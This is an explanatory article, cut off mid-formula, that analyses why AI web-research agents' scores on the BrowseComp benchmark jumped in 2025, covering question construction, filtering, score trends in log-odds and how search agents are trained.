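# BrowseComp and the 2025 jump in web research by AI agents: what caused it

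## What does BrowseComp test, and what is a deep-research agent?

BrowseComp is a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing AI systems, that OpenAI released in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions have answers that are on the public web but hard to find, and each answer is short, such as a name, a date or a title. The systems that do well on it are deep-research agents, which are language models that search the web, read the results and search again over many steps before answering. When the test came out, OpenAI's general chat model GPT-4o scored near zero even with a browsing tool, according to *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, a summary of the release by the software company Weights & Biases. Deep research, the agent OpenAI had launched that February, scored 51.5%. By 2026 the leaderboard site Steel.dev listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. AI systems changed in several ways over that period,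 and working out which changes raised the scores takes some detail about the test and the agents.

### Questions written backwards

The people who wrote the questions for OpenAI started with the answer. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a later benchmark, a writer picked a known fact and added conditions to the question until only that fact satisfied all of them. Each condition alone fits many candidates, so no single condition identifies the answer.

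An invented question shows how this works. In the 1970s a crew shot a feature film on an island with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants; its director never made another feature, and its composer had trained as a dentist. What is the film's title? Suppose that the world produced 40,000 feature films in that decade, and assume the following shares for the clues:

| Clue | Share of films that fit | Films left |
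|---|---|---|
| Feature film of the 1970s | all | 40,000 |
| Shot on a very small island | 1 in 200 | 200 |
| Director's only feature | 1 in 5 | 40 |
| Composer trained as a dentist | 1 in 400 | 1 |

The last row holds one film because the writer started from it. If the clues are independent, the expected number of other films that also fit is 39,999 × 1/200 × 1/5 × 1/400, or about 0.1, so roughly one in ten questions built to these proportions would have a second correct answer that its writer never noticed. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, found such questions when they built a Chinese counterpart by the same backward method. They had several AI agents attempt the 404 questions that had survived their difficulty check. Human annotators then reviewed the agents' answers and removed 115 questions because another answer also fit.

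The rarest clue is a poor place to start searching, since nobody keeps a list of films by their composers' first professions. A searcher would more likely assemble the 200 island films from scattered pages and go through them. At five minutes a film, that takes nearly 17 hours, while someone who already has the right title can check it in five minutes. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap between finding and checking in the real questions. It paired 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 93.5% right when it was given the documents that supported each answer, so very little of the difficulty is in reading.

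Real BrowseComp questions are more complex than the film example. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) broke them down into graphs in which each node is a person, thing or attribute, and each link is a logical step, such as intersecting two groups or moving from a film to its composer. BrowseComp questions averaged 8.85 nodes and about 129 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 5.83 nodes and 65 tokens for DeepSearchQA, another search benchmark.

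Weights & Biases reports that the question writers chose subjects they already knew, so the mix of topics, from entertainment and sports to science and history, reflects their interests rather than what people need to look up. OpenAI encrypts the questions it distributes and discourages people from reprinting them, to keep the answers from leaking.

### Difficulty checks and the human baseline

*BrowseComp* (Lee, 2025) lists three checks that each question had to pass. First, the answer could not appear in the first few pages of Google results. According to *LakeQA*, the writer had to run up to five simple searches to check this. Second, GPT-4o with and without browsing, OpenAI's o1 and an early version of deep research all had to fail to answer the question, which necessarily lowers those models' scores. Third, a second person tried the question for ten minutes, and if they found the answer,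 the writer made the question harder.

OpenAI then dropped 21 of the original 1,287 questions because their answers were ambiguous or wrong, but some faulty questions remained. Chen and colleagues set aside 13 questions as ambiguous, for instance because several usernames were equally correct, and found one whose writer had mistaken two people with the same name for one person. Another 42 depend on distances from Google Maps, which an agent that can only search documents cannot look up.

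To see how hard the finished set was for people, OpenAI had trainers attempt 1,255 of the questions, with no trainer working on a question they had written. According to Weights & Biases, they answered 29.2% within two hours and gave up on the rest, and 86.4% of their answers matched the reference answer. This means they gave the reference answer to about a quarter of the questions attempted. A mismatch could mean that the trainer was wrong or that the question had a second good answer.

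Other groups have found people in a similar range. Wang and colleagues created newer questions modelled on BrowseComp's and gave six people a browser, no AI assistant and two hours per question. The six solved 22%. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), another successor, screened the annotators it hired by requiring at least two correct answers on ten BrowseComp questions, with at least two hours spent on a question before giving up. These figures describe people working alone with limited time, so they are a fair gauge of how laborious the questions are but a poor guide to what a librarian could do in a week.

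### Grading, and what the test leaves out

An agent must reply with an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure between 0% and 100%. A second language model then compares the exact answer with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. In the version of the instructions that Chen and colleagues printed, the grader must not try to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, but it may allow a small margin on numbers. Groups use different graders (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a Claude model), but the choice probably matters little because the answers are so short.

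The confidence figures are used to calculate a separate measure, calibration error. If an agent states 90% confidence on a hundred answers and sixty are right, the gap is 30 points. Calibration error is the average of these gaps across confidence levels, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, a re-implementation in the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of tests, came within one percentage point of OpenAI's accuracy for GPT-4o and o1, partly on subsets of the questions. But its calibration errors differed from OpenAI's by up to 17 points, and OpenAI had not given its formula for calibration error.

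Long replies do badly under this way of grading. In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) ran Anthropic's and Google's research products on 60 BrowseComp questions and recorded no correct answers from either. They noted that both products often returned long reports when the test required a concise answer. When they removed the step in their own agent that forces the required format, its score on 20 questions fell from five correct answers to zero. The samples are tiny, but presentation can clearly contribute to a score of zero on BrowseComp.

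Companies sell these agents to write long reports. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) offers a cited report "at the level of a research analyst" to people working in finance, science, policy and engineering. BrowseComp does not measure whether such a report covers its subject, weighs sources that disagree or cites them accurately. Every question has one fixed answer, so the agent never has to find out what a user with a vague request wants. The questions are in English and limited to text. Weights & Biases likens the test to a programming contest, which is a useful but incomplete measure of a programmer's ability.

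### One run of an agent

A language model by itself only produces text and cannot open a web page. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, keeps track of the model's working memory and sets the limits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this software scaffolding. A run starts when the harness gives the model the question, some instructions and a list of tools. The model writes out its reasoning and then a search request in a set format. The harness passes the request to the retriever, the component that finds documents for a query, and pastes the results into the model's working memory. In the setup of Chen and colleagues, the results were the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. The model reads the results and writes its next step.

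On the film question, an agent might first search for 1970s productions on small islands and find a regional archive's list. It picks four titles from the list and looks up each director. Three of the directors went on to make other films, which rules out their titles. The fourth did not, but an obituary of that film's composer describes a lifelong musician, so the agent drops that title too and searches again, perhaps in the island's own language. Eventually one title passes every check and the agent gives it as the answer. The full record of reasoning, searches, pages and final answer is called a trajectory.

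OpenAI's announcement includes part of a real record, from a question in GAIA, a different benchmark. It shows nine searches and ten page visits before OpenAI cuts it short to avoid revealing the answer. Along the way, the agent flags that a site may be blocking it, raises the option of using a cached copy, finds a promising conference, and later widens its search when the first candidates do not fit.

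The agent may name a likely film from memory and search for confirmation, instead of following clues from page to page. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where agents' queries came from on the fixed collection of *BrowseComp-Plus*. More than half of the queries relied on information that appeared in the model's own reasoning before any retrieved document mentioned it.

The run ends when the model gives its answer or the harness stops it, and the limits vary widely. Allabadi and colleagues allowed six rounds of searching and 210 seconds. OpenAI's deep research takes 5 to 30 minutes. For the Claude Opus 5 result on Steel.dev, the limit was 10 million tokens per question, and the harness compacted the accumulated material at 200,000 tokens so that the search could continue. Clearing or summarising material in this way is called context management.

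### What changed between GPT-4o and deep research

Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which produces a base model. Any later training is called post-training, and it takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, which for a search agent are recorded trajectories that ended in a right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the rewarded ones more likely. Agentic reinforcement learning applies this to attempts that use tools over many steps. *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues that supervised fine-tuning fixes a model's search habits in advance, while reinforcement learning lets it find better ones. This claim needs testing against experiments.

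A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's first was o1. Developers often combine reinforcement learning with training on supervised examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model to make R1-Zero, then added supervised examples to make its better-known R1.

Two other factors can raise a score without any training. One is test-time compute, the computation used while answering, whether for longer reasoning, more searches or several attempts in parallel. The other is the retriever. An older type ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while newer ones compare numerical representations of meaning and can match a page that uses different wording. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore says that any benchmark result must be reported with the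 exact model and the settings used.

Deep research differed from GPT-4o in most of these respects at once. It ran on an early version of o3, the reasoning model that followed o1. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that the company used reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks to teach the model to search, click, scroll and run Python code. The post-training therefore added both general training in reasoning and specific training in web research. Deep research also used more test-time compute than a chat reply, because it searched for many minutes before answering. For the finished o3, OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports a tenfold increase over earlier work in both training compute for reinforcement learning and reasoning while answering.

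The base model may have stayed the same. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* points out that OpenAI keeps secret which of its models it built on which. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What is o3's base model?*, argues that o3 uses GPT-4o's base, because the smaller o3-mini has the same late-2023 knowledge cut-off as GPT-4o. This evidence is indirect, since OpenAI could have given a new base model the same cut-off. If o3 does use GPT-4o's base, the first jump on BrowseComp came from post-training, test-time compute and tools, and the question is how much each contributed. Otherwise, a better base model was also a cause.

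## How fast did scores rise, and was it a break in the trend?

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, answers about 1% of BrowseComp's questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, answers 91.5% correctly. Nearly half of that rise came between the reasoning model o1 and deep research, two systems that OpenAI launched only two months apart.

Most of the scores below come from Steel.dev, which collects them from developers' own announcements. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the score for ChatGPT agent, a product that combined deep research with a tool for operating websites. The trade publication R&D World (2026) gives the scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last score. Buntz (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as new in R&D World on 3 September.

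| Launch | System | Tools in the test | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | none | 0.6% | −5.11 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | browsing | 1.9% | −3.94 |
| December 2024 | o1 | none | 9.9% | −2.21 |
| 2 February 2025 | deep research | browsing, Python | 51.5% | 0.06 |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | none | 0.9% | −4.70 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | browsing, Python | 49.7% | −0.01 |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | visual and text browsers, terminal, direct links to other software | 68.9% | 0.80 |
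| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | search and browsing | 54.9% | 0.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | ChatGPT search | 65.8% | 0.65 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT search | 82.7% | 1.56 |
| by May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | search, page fetching, code | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| by June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | not stated; one agent | 88.0% | 1.99 |
| by June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | not stated; several agents | 93.3% | 2.63 |
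| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | not stated | 91.5% | 2.38 |

The tools differ from row to row, and they affect the scores. GPT-5 came out three weeks after ChatGPT agent and scored 14 points lower. OpenAI does not explain the gap, but ChatGPT agent had its own virtual computer, on which it could open a page in one browser, download a file, process it in the terminal and view the result in a second browser. A single model's score can also change a lot with its settings. Steel.dev lists the Chinese model GLM-4.7 at 52.0%, and at 67.5% when its harness managed the context.

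o3 answered 23 fewer questions correctly than deep research, a gap close to what chance alone could produce on a test of this size. Yet OpenAI (2025) presented o3 as a general model that decides when to use tools and typically answers in under a minute. So by April 2025, scoring about half no longer required a product built for research.

Scores rose quickly again in early 2026, when OpenAI's score went up 17 points in about three months, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* says the company tested the newer model at a later date, so its score reflects changes in the search system and the web as well as in the model. OpenAI also blocked a longer list of sites that contained benchmark answers, which if anything should have lowered the score.

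Since then the top scores have converged. OpenAI reports 90.4% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a range of 14 questions. GPT-6 Astra missed about 108, and some of those are presumably faulty questions that OpenAI never removed. Developers may be losing interest in the test. In November 2026 the benchmark table for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* omitted BrowseComp and used a different test, WANDR, for agentic search.

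### The climb in log-odds

A discontinuity is a period when progress is much faster than before. Percentage scores are awkward for comparing rates of progress because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. A gain of one percentage point doubles the number of questions a model can answer if it starts at 1%, but barely changes that number if it starts at 50%.

Log-odds avoid this. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Each one-unit increase in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting score.

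GPT-4o with browsing got one question right for every 52 it got wrong, which gives log-odds of −3.94. The o1 model got one right for every nine wrong (−2.21), deep research got about as many right as wrong (0.06), and GPT-6 Astra gets almost eleven right for every one wrong (2.38). The total rise is 6.32 units, divided as follows.

| Stretch | Months between launches | Rise in log-odds | Share of the climb | Rise per month |
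|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with browsing to o1 | 6.8 | 1.74 | 27% | 0.26 |
| o1 to deep research | 1.9 | 2.27 | 36% | 1.2 |
| deep research to GPT-6 Astra | 19 | 2.32 | 37% | 0.12 |

Deep research brought a little over a third of the rise in under two months. That was four to five times the earlier pace and nearly ten times the average pace afterwards. Even in the fast stretch between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rise was only about 0.3 a month.

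The split depends on where the climb starts, however. GPT-4o without browsing is the fairer baseline for o1, because neither had any tools. Measured from there, the climb is 7.49 units, and the step from GPT-4o to o1 becomes the largest of the three at 2.90, or 39%. Deep research's share falls to 30%. On this reading, the bigger change came with the first reasoning model, before any agent took the test, and people overlooked it because a rise from 0.6% to 9.9% looks small.

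That reading depends heavily on very few questions. GPT-4o's 0.6% is eight right answers out of 1,266, and its 1.9% with browsing is 24. Twelve more right answers would have raised the browsing score by 0.41 in log-odds, but deep research's score by only 0.04. Scores at the bottom of the scale are therefore much less certain than those in the middle, and the step from o1 (125 right answers) to deep research (652) is better measured than any earlier step.

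All-or-nothing grading can also turn steady improvement into a jump. Suppose that a question takes eight steps in a row, about the number of linked items in a typical BrowseComp question, and that an agent which gets any step wrong fails the question. An agent that gets each step right 75% of the time will answer 0.75⁸, or 10%, of such questions. At 92% per step it will answer 51%. Working backwards from the actual scores gives the following:

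| System | Score | Implied success per step | Implied failure per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% | 61% | 39% |
| o1 | 9.9% | 75% | 25% |
| deep research | 51.5% | 92% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 99% | 1% |

These percentages are only an illustration, because real agents notice mistakes and go back. Even so, a 17-point rise in the success rate per step could produce a 42-point jump in the score. The failure rate per step still falls by two-thirds between o1 and deep research, which is a lot for two months, so all-or-nothing grading makes the jump look larger but does not explain it.

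### No earlier trend to break

The comparison of rates has a weakness on any scale, because the earlier rate is a line through the scores of only two models, which OpenAI picked as baselines. A line fits any two points, so the fit is not evidence of a steady trend. OpenAI published BrowseComp two months after it launched deep research and scored its older models then, so nobody had been competing on the test in 2024.

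Extending that line gives a rough estimate of how early deep research arrived. At the pace from GPT-4o with browsing to o1, scores would have taken about nine months to rise from 9.9% to 51.5%, which makes deep research seven months early. At the faster pace between the two models without tools, it was a little over three months early. Either would be a notable advance, but neither would put it years ahead of the trend. Launch dates also reflect when a company chose to release a product, and OpenAI had been working on deep research and o3 for an unknown time before February.

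The most useful missing number is a score for o1 with browsing. In the table, o1 had no web access and deep research could search for half an hour, so the gap between their scores reflects both web access and everything else that changed. Browsing raised GPT-4o's score by 1.17 in log-odds. If o1 had gained as much, it would have scored about 26%, and the gap between it and deep research would have shrunk from 2.27 to 1.10.

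o1 might not have gained as much, but DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model of the same generation, gives some indication. *BrowseMaster* (2025) describes R1 as scoring near zero on BrowseComp without web access. With a harness that split the work between a planning agent and an executing agent, the system reached 30%. A later version of R1, in a simpler harness with a fixed workflow, is on Steel.dev's list at 8.9%. The *BrowseMaster* team built its harness after BrowseComp had come out and could tune it to the test, so 30% is probably a high estimate of what an outside team could have scored with o1 in late 2024. If o1 would have reached 30%, the step from there to deep research was 0.91.

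The time other companies took to match deep research is another measure of the size of the step. Companies moving along a common trend should catch up within a few months. On Steel.dev's list, the first models from other developers to beat deep research on the full test are Google's Gemini 3 Pro (59.2%) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (60.2%). Both date from November 2025, nine months after deep research's launch and seven months after the test's release.

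Some commercial systems for such work scored far lower. The search company Parallel tested Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, and they scored 6% and 7%. Parallel sells a competing product and the sample is small, but tuning is unlikely to close a gap of 45 points. Academic groups also scored far lower. The agent that Allabadi and colleagues improved in 2025 answered six of their 60 test questions, up from none for the version they started with.

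A nine-month lead is better evidence of a real break than the two-point trend line because it does not depend on how OpenAI chose its baselines. The lead was still measured on a test that OpenAI wrote.

### What the question filter did to the scores

OpenAI included a question only if GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of deep research all failed it. One could therefore object that the older models score badly because OpenAI excluded the questions they could answer, and that scores jump because a new model is taking a test designed to defeat the old ones.

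How much the filter lowers a score depends on how consistently the model solves the same questions. For example, a model that solves 100 of 1,000 draft questions half the time, and the other 900 never, would score 5%. Discarding the questions it solves on a first attempt would remove about 50. Of the 950 that remain, there are 50 it still solves half the time, so on a second attempt it would solve about 25, a score of 2.6%.

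Suppose instead that the model solves the same 50 questions every time and never any others. Its score before the filter is again 5%. The filter removes all 50, so its score afterwards is zero.

The second case cannot describe o1, because o1 correctly answered 9.9% of a set of questions it had already failed. Its successes must vary from one attempt to the next, so we can work backwards from that score to estimate what o1 would have scored on the unfiltered draft questions. The table assumes that o1 can solve a certain group of questions, that it solves each of these with the same probability, and that the filter gave it one attempt.

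| Chance that o1 solves a question within its reach | o1's score before the filter | Step from o1 to deep research, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 2.15 |
| 50% | 17% | 1.68 |
| 80% | 33% | 0.76 |

In the last column, deep research stays at 51.5%. In the bottom row, the filter accounts for two-thirds of the apparent jump, so the objection could in principle be strong.

But the filter also lowered deep research's score. Under the assumption in the bottom row, an agent that scores 51.5% on questions it has already failed once would have scored 72% on the drafts, which brings the step back up to 1.65. The assumption in the middle row can't produce a score of 51.5%, because an agent that solves questions half the time can't score above 50% on questions it has already failed, even if all of them are within its reach. The version that OpenAI scored must therefore have been more consistent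 than that, or better than the version in the filter.

The deep research model in the results was probably better than the early version OpenAI used for the filter. If so, the filter lowered o1's score more than deep research's, and the objection still partly holds. The true increase is somewhere between the figures with and without the correction for deep research.

GPT-4.5, a newer and larger chat model than GPT-4o, gives a rough check on the filter's effect because OpenAI did not use it to select the questions. If GPT-4o scored near zero mainly because OpenAI had removed the questions it happened to know, GPT-4.5 should have done noticeably better, but it answered 11 questions correctly, against GPT-4o's eight. R1 was not used in the filter either, and without web access it also scored near zero, below o1, which was used in the filter. The check is only partial because models learn from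 much of the same public text, so removing questions that one model can answer also removes some that others could. Still, the questions appear to have been hard for chat models in general, not just for the ones OpenAI used to select them.

This arithmetic also leaves out an effect of the filter. Because of the search checks and the ten-minute human attempt, a system that gives up after a few searches will fail nearly every question, even if it is good at ordinary lookups. If persistence rose gradually, scores would therefore stay near zero for a long time, then climb steeply once agents could search for longer than the filter had. Other tests, with differently checked questions, can show whether the jump was as large elsewhere.

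### GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp-ZH

GAIA is a set of real-world questions, at three levels of difficulty, that require reasoning, web browsing, tool use and working with images and files. Unlike BrowseComp, it had a public leaderboard before February 2025, so deep research's score can be compared with an earlier record. OpenAI reported 67.4% for a single attempt, against a previous best of 63.6%, an increase of 0.16 in log-odds. On the hardest level the score rose from 42.3% to 47.6%. With a consensus of 64 attempts, deep research reached 72.6% overall, still only nine points above the previous best. OpenAI blocked several websites during the test because GAIA's answers had leaked widely.

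There are two plausible explanations for the modest gain on GAIA. One is that GAIA demands less persistence than BrowseComp, so an agent that can search for half an hour has less of an advantage. The other is that teams had already been tuning agents for GAIA, which made the previous record harder to beat. BrowseComp had no such entries, and its best score before deep research came from a model without web access. If the second explanation is right, part of BrowseComp's jump arose only because nobody had entered a good agent earlier. *BrowseMaster* scored 30% with R1, which supports this explanation, but the poor results of the commercial products that Parallel tested count against it.

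Humanity's Last Exam consists of over 3,000 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Its makers had also screened the questions against leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and o1, so it is not an unfiltered test. Deep research was not part of that screening, which if anything should have exaggerated its lead. OpenAI gave these results at the launch:

| Model | Score on Humanity's Last Exam |
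|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% |
| o1 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.0% |
| deep research, with browsing and Python | 26.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were tested only on the questions without images. Deep research scored 17.5 points higher than o1. In log-odds, the gain is 1.29, a little over half the gain on BrowseComp.

Much of that gain came from a better reasoning model rather than from searching. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) reports 20.2% for the finished o3 without tools. The improvement from o1 to o3 therefore accounts for 11 of the 17.5 points, or 72% of the gain in log-odds. The comparison is slightly inexact, because deep research used an early o3 and the exam's makers had revised the questions in between. Even so, it suggests that a large part of what looked like a new skill in web research was general progress that would have appeared on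 any hard test.

After the release of deep research, scores on BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam rose at similar rates. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, OpenAI reported 41.6% for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. From deep research to Fable 5.2, the score rose by 2.07 in log-odds over 21 months, or 0.10 a month, compared with 0.12 a month on BrowseComp.

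BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese counterpart, has the questions most like BrowseComp's, but its filter for easy questions was weaker. Zhou and colleagues revised a question for being too easy only if GPT-4o and DeepSeek, both with web search, consistently found the answer with little effort. They didn't use o1 or deep research in that check, but they did use both in a later check for questions with more than one valid answer. Dropping those questions probably raised both systems' scores, because it removed cases where they had given a good answer that did not match the reference.

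Deep research scored 42.9% on the 289 remaining questions, against 6.2% for GPT-4o without browsing. This gap looks less like another jump when other models are included. o1, also without browsing, scored 29.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.3%. In log-odds, o1 had already covered three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4o to deep research, leaving a last step of 0.60.

The same pattern held at other companies. DeepSeek's R1 scored 23.2%, compared with 8.7% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 17.7%, up from 5.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these models could search, so their gains are hard to attribute to training in web research.

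Adding a search tool did not reliably help. DeepSeek's own chat product, with reasoning and web search switched on, scored 7.6%, a third of what R1 scored without search. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model relied on poor search results over its own better knowledge, and they note that the product searched only once per question. Kimi and Tencent's Yuanbao, which also searched once, scored 8.0% and 12.2%, while the products that searched repeatedly scored 22.6% (Perplexity), 26.0% (Doubao) and 42.9% (deep research). The products differ in many other ways, so repeated searching may not fully explain the gap. Still, these results undercut the assumption that o1 would have scored far higher with browsing than without it, and with a crude search tool it might have scored lower.

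Here are GAIA and the three tests with a matching series of scores for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 worked without browsing on those three tests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Deep research | Step from GPT-4o to o1 | Step to deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 0.6% | 9.9% | 51.5% | 2.90 | 2.27 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.3% | 9.1% | 26.6% | 1.08 | 1.29 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 6.2% | 29.1% | 42.9% | 1.83 | 0.60 |
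| GAIA | – | – | 67.4% | – | 0.16 (from the earlier record of 63.6%) |

Deep research improved on its predecessors everywhere, but its gain on BrowseComp was almost four times its gain on the Chinese counterpart. Several things could explain the difference. BrowseComp's stricter filter lowered o1's score. OpenAI built deep research largely for an English-speaking market, and Zhou and colleagues describe Chinese sources as scattered across platforms that search engines index badly. o1 could also answer far more of the Chinese questions from memory, which left less room for search to improve the score. Finally, Steel.dev records a note by OpenAI that it had trained deep research for tasks like those in BrowseComp, so the test was closer to this agent's training than to any other system's.

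Later scores on BrowseComp-ZH suggest that language was a good part of the reason. *SearchArt* (2026), which compares its own search agents with commercial models, lists GPT-5 at 63% on the Chinese test. That is 20 points above deep research, compared with a lead of only three points on the English test. Scores therefore rose more gradually in Chinese than in English, where the gain came in one big step.

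In early 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's score rose sharply on BrowseComp but not on BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese benchmark. On BrowseComp it went from 65.8% with GPT-5.2 to 82.7% with GPT-5.4. On BrowseComp-ZH, *SearchArt* reports 76.1% for GPT-5.2 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4. The two Chinese scores may come from different harnesses, and a difference of a few points on 289 questions is not meaningful, but a general improvement as large as the BrowseComp gain should have been visible. This second jump looks more specific to BrowseComp and to OpenAI's search system than the first.

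The evidence for a jump in early 2025 is stronger. The jump remains after a change of scale, and the filter could explain all of it only under assumptions more extreme than any in the table above. Other developers took nine months to match it. But 2.27 in log-odds is the highest estimate of its size. Giving o1 a good harness or correcting for the filter reduces the estimate to roughly 1 to 1.5, enough to take a model from 20% to about 45%. The results on Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp-ZH show a jump of about that size or smaller. Part of the jump also came from better general reasoning, which o3 showed on Humanity's Last Exam without opening any web pages.

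## How is a model trained by reinforcement to search the web?

OpenAI has described only in outline how it trained deep research from an early version of o3. Some of the browsing tasks had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of points that a good reply should cover. A reasoning model graded each reply against the answer or the rubric, according to OpenAI's system card. The card does not give the number of tasks, the algorithm or the amount of computation. Several open projects have published these details for their own agents, and their procedure is the best available guide, though OpenAI's may differ.

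Three weeks after the launch, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product at OpenAI, said a little more in *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. When the hosts asked how much of the product's "magic" came from web access and how much from the model's reasoning, Fulford said it was "definitely a combination". She said much of the analytical skill came from o3 itself, and the browsing training made the agent more flexible and creative in its searches. As evidence, she said that rival search products, which were not trained end to end, adapted less well to what they found. (End-to-end training rewards the result of a whole search instead of training each part separately.) But those products also ran on different models, so the comparison can't show how much the browsing training contributed.

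Tobin argued against the usual way of building agents, in which a programmer writes the sequence of steps and a language model only makes decisions within it. For the film question, such a program might search for each clue, collect the titles and look for overlaps. It would fail if the only list of island films were a scanned catalogue that the programmer had not planned for. Tobin had built agents this way at a startup and found them quick to prototype but unreliable in real use. He said the models also made bad decisions because nobody had trained them for those particular decisions. He and Fulford still recommend hand-written logic for predictable workflows and for firm rules, such as keeping an agent out of a database. Hand-written structure may achieve more than Tobin's account suggests, since R1 reached 30% on BrowseComp in the *BrowseMaster* team's harness.

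Fulford's team first built a demonstration by prompting existing models, without training any, according to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, a lightly edited, AI-written summary of a talk she gave. A BrowseComp score for that prototype would show directly what the training added. Fulford also said that the finished o3 searches well "because it's trained with the same tools and browsing datasets". This shared training helps explain why o3 nearly matched deep research, and it means that o3's score is not evidence that general reasoning was enough without practice at browsing.

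### Making questions that are hard to search for

Tobin called the quality of the training data "probably the biggest determining factor" in the quality of the model. For reinforcement learning, the questions must be hard and have answers that a program can check. Older question sets such as HotpotQA were too easy, because a model could often answer their questions with a few searches for clearly named people or things.

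In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) generated harder questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked entries about people, places and things. Their program starts at one entry and follows five to nine links. At each step it considers only entries with four to eight links of their own, because heavily linked entries tend to be famous and easy to guess. A language model then picks the most relevant one. The answer is an attribute of the last entry, such as a date.

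Suppose a chain of facts leads from a film to its composer, to the dental school where he trained, to the school's founder, to the founder's home town, and to a bridge in that town. The question asks what year the bridge opened. If it names the film, anyone can answer it by looking up each fact in turn. A language model therefore replaces the names with vague descriptions. The film becomes "a feature shot on a small island in the 1970s" and the school becomes "an institution founded before the First World War", which leaves no name to type into a search engine.

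As a last step, Lu and colleagues gave each question four times to a model with basic search, such as GPT-4o, and discarded it if any attempt succeeded. This left 3,250 questions. The AI company Z.AI used this kind of data in training its GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 models. Lu's group also had people write almost 3,000 English questions modelled directly on BrowseComp's, and training on these comes close to practising for the test.

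Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) built the graphs for *WebSailor* from live web pages. They started with an obscure entry in the database Wikidata, searched the web for related things, and then continued from either a new find or an earlier one, so the graph branched and overlapped. One of their questions asks for a scientific chronology that ends in the year an early Christian hymn-writer died. The answer is a tree-ring record covering AD 300 to 450. The graphs in the next version, *WebSailor-V2* (2025), also contain deliberate loops.

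Blurring the clues can let in a second correct answer, a flaw that also affects some BrowseComp questions. In training, a model that finds this second answer is penalised despite searching well. In *Marco DeepResearch*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had one model look for other answers that fitted all the clues. Whenever it found one, another model added a clue to rule it out, for up to ten rounds. Agents trained on the checked questions scored one to two points higher on three tests, but no higher on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions.

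### Copying successful searches first

Most of these projects begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect examples by giving a strong model the questions and a browser and keeping its successful trajectories. Lu and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and kept 858 trajectories. Li and colleagues used open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, but kept only their actions and the search results. The original reasoning would have filled the student model's context window, so another model wrote a short justification for each step. The team also dropped trajectories with five or fewer tool calls to exclude easy cases. The remaining examples, just over 2,000, were enough for fine-tuning.

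A trajectory mixes text that the model wrote with text that came from the web, and training should apply only to the former. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, each search returned 2,560 tokens. If the model writes 200 tokens per step, 93% of the trajectory is search results. Without a correction, most of the training would go into predicting web pages. Zhu and colleagues give the correction as a formula for the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

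Loss = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

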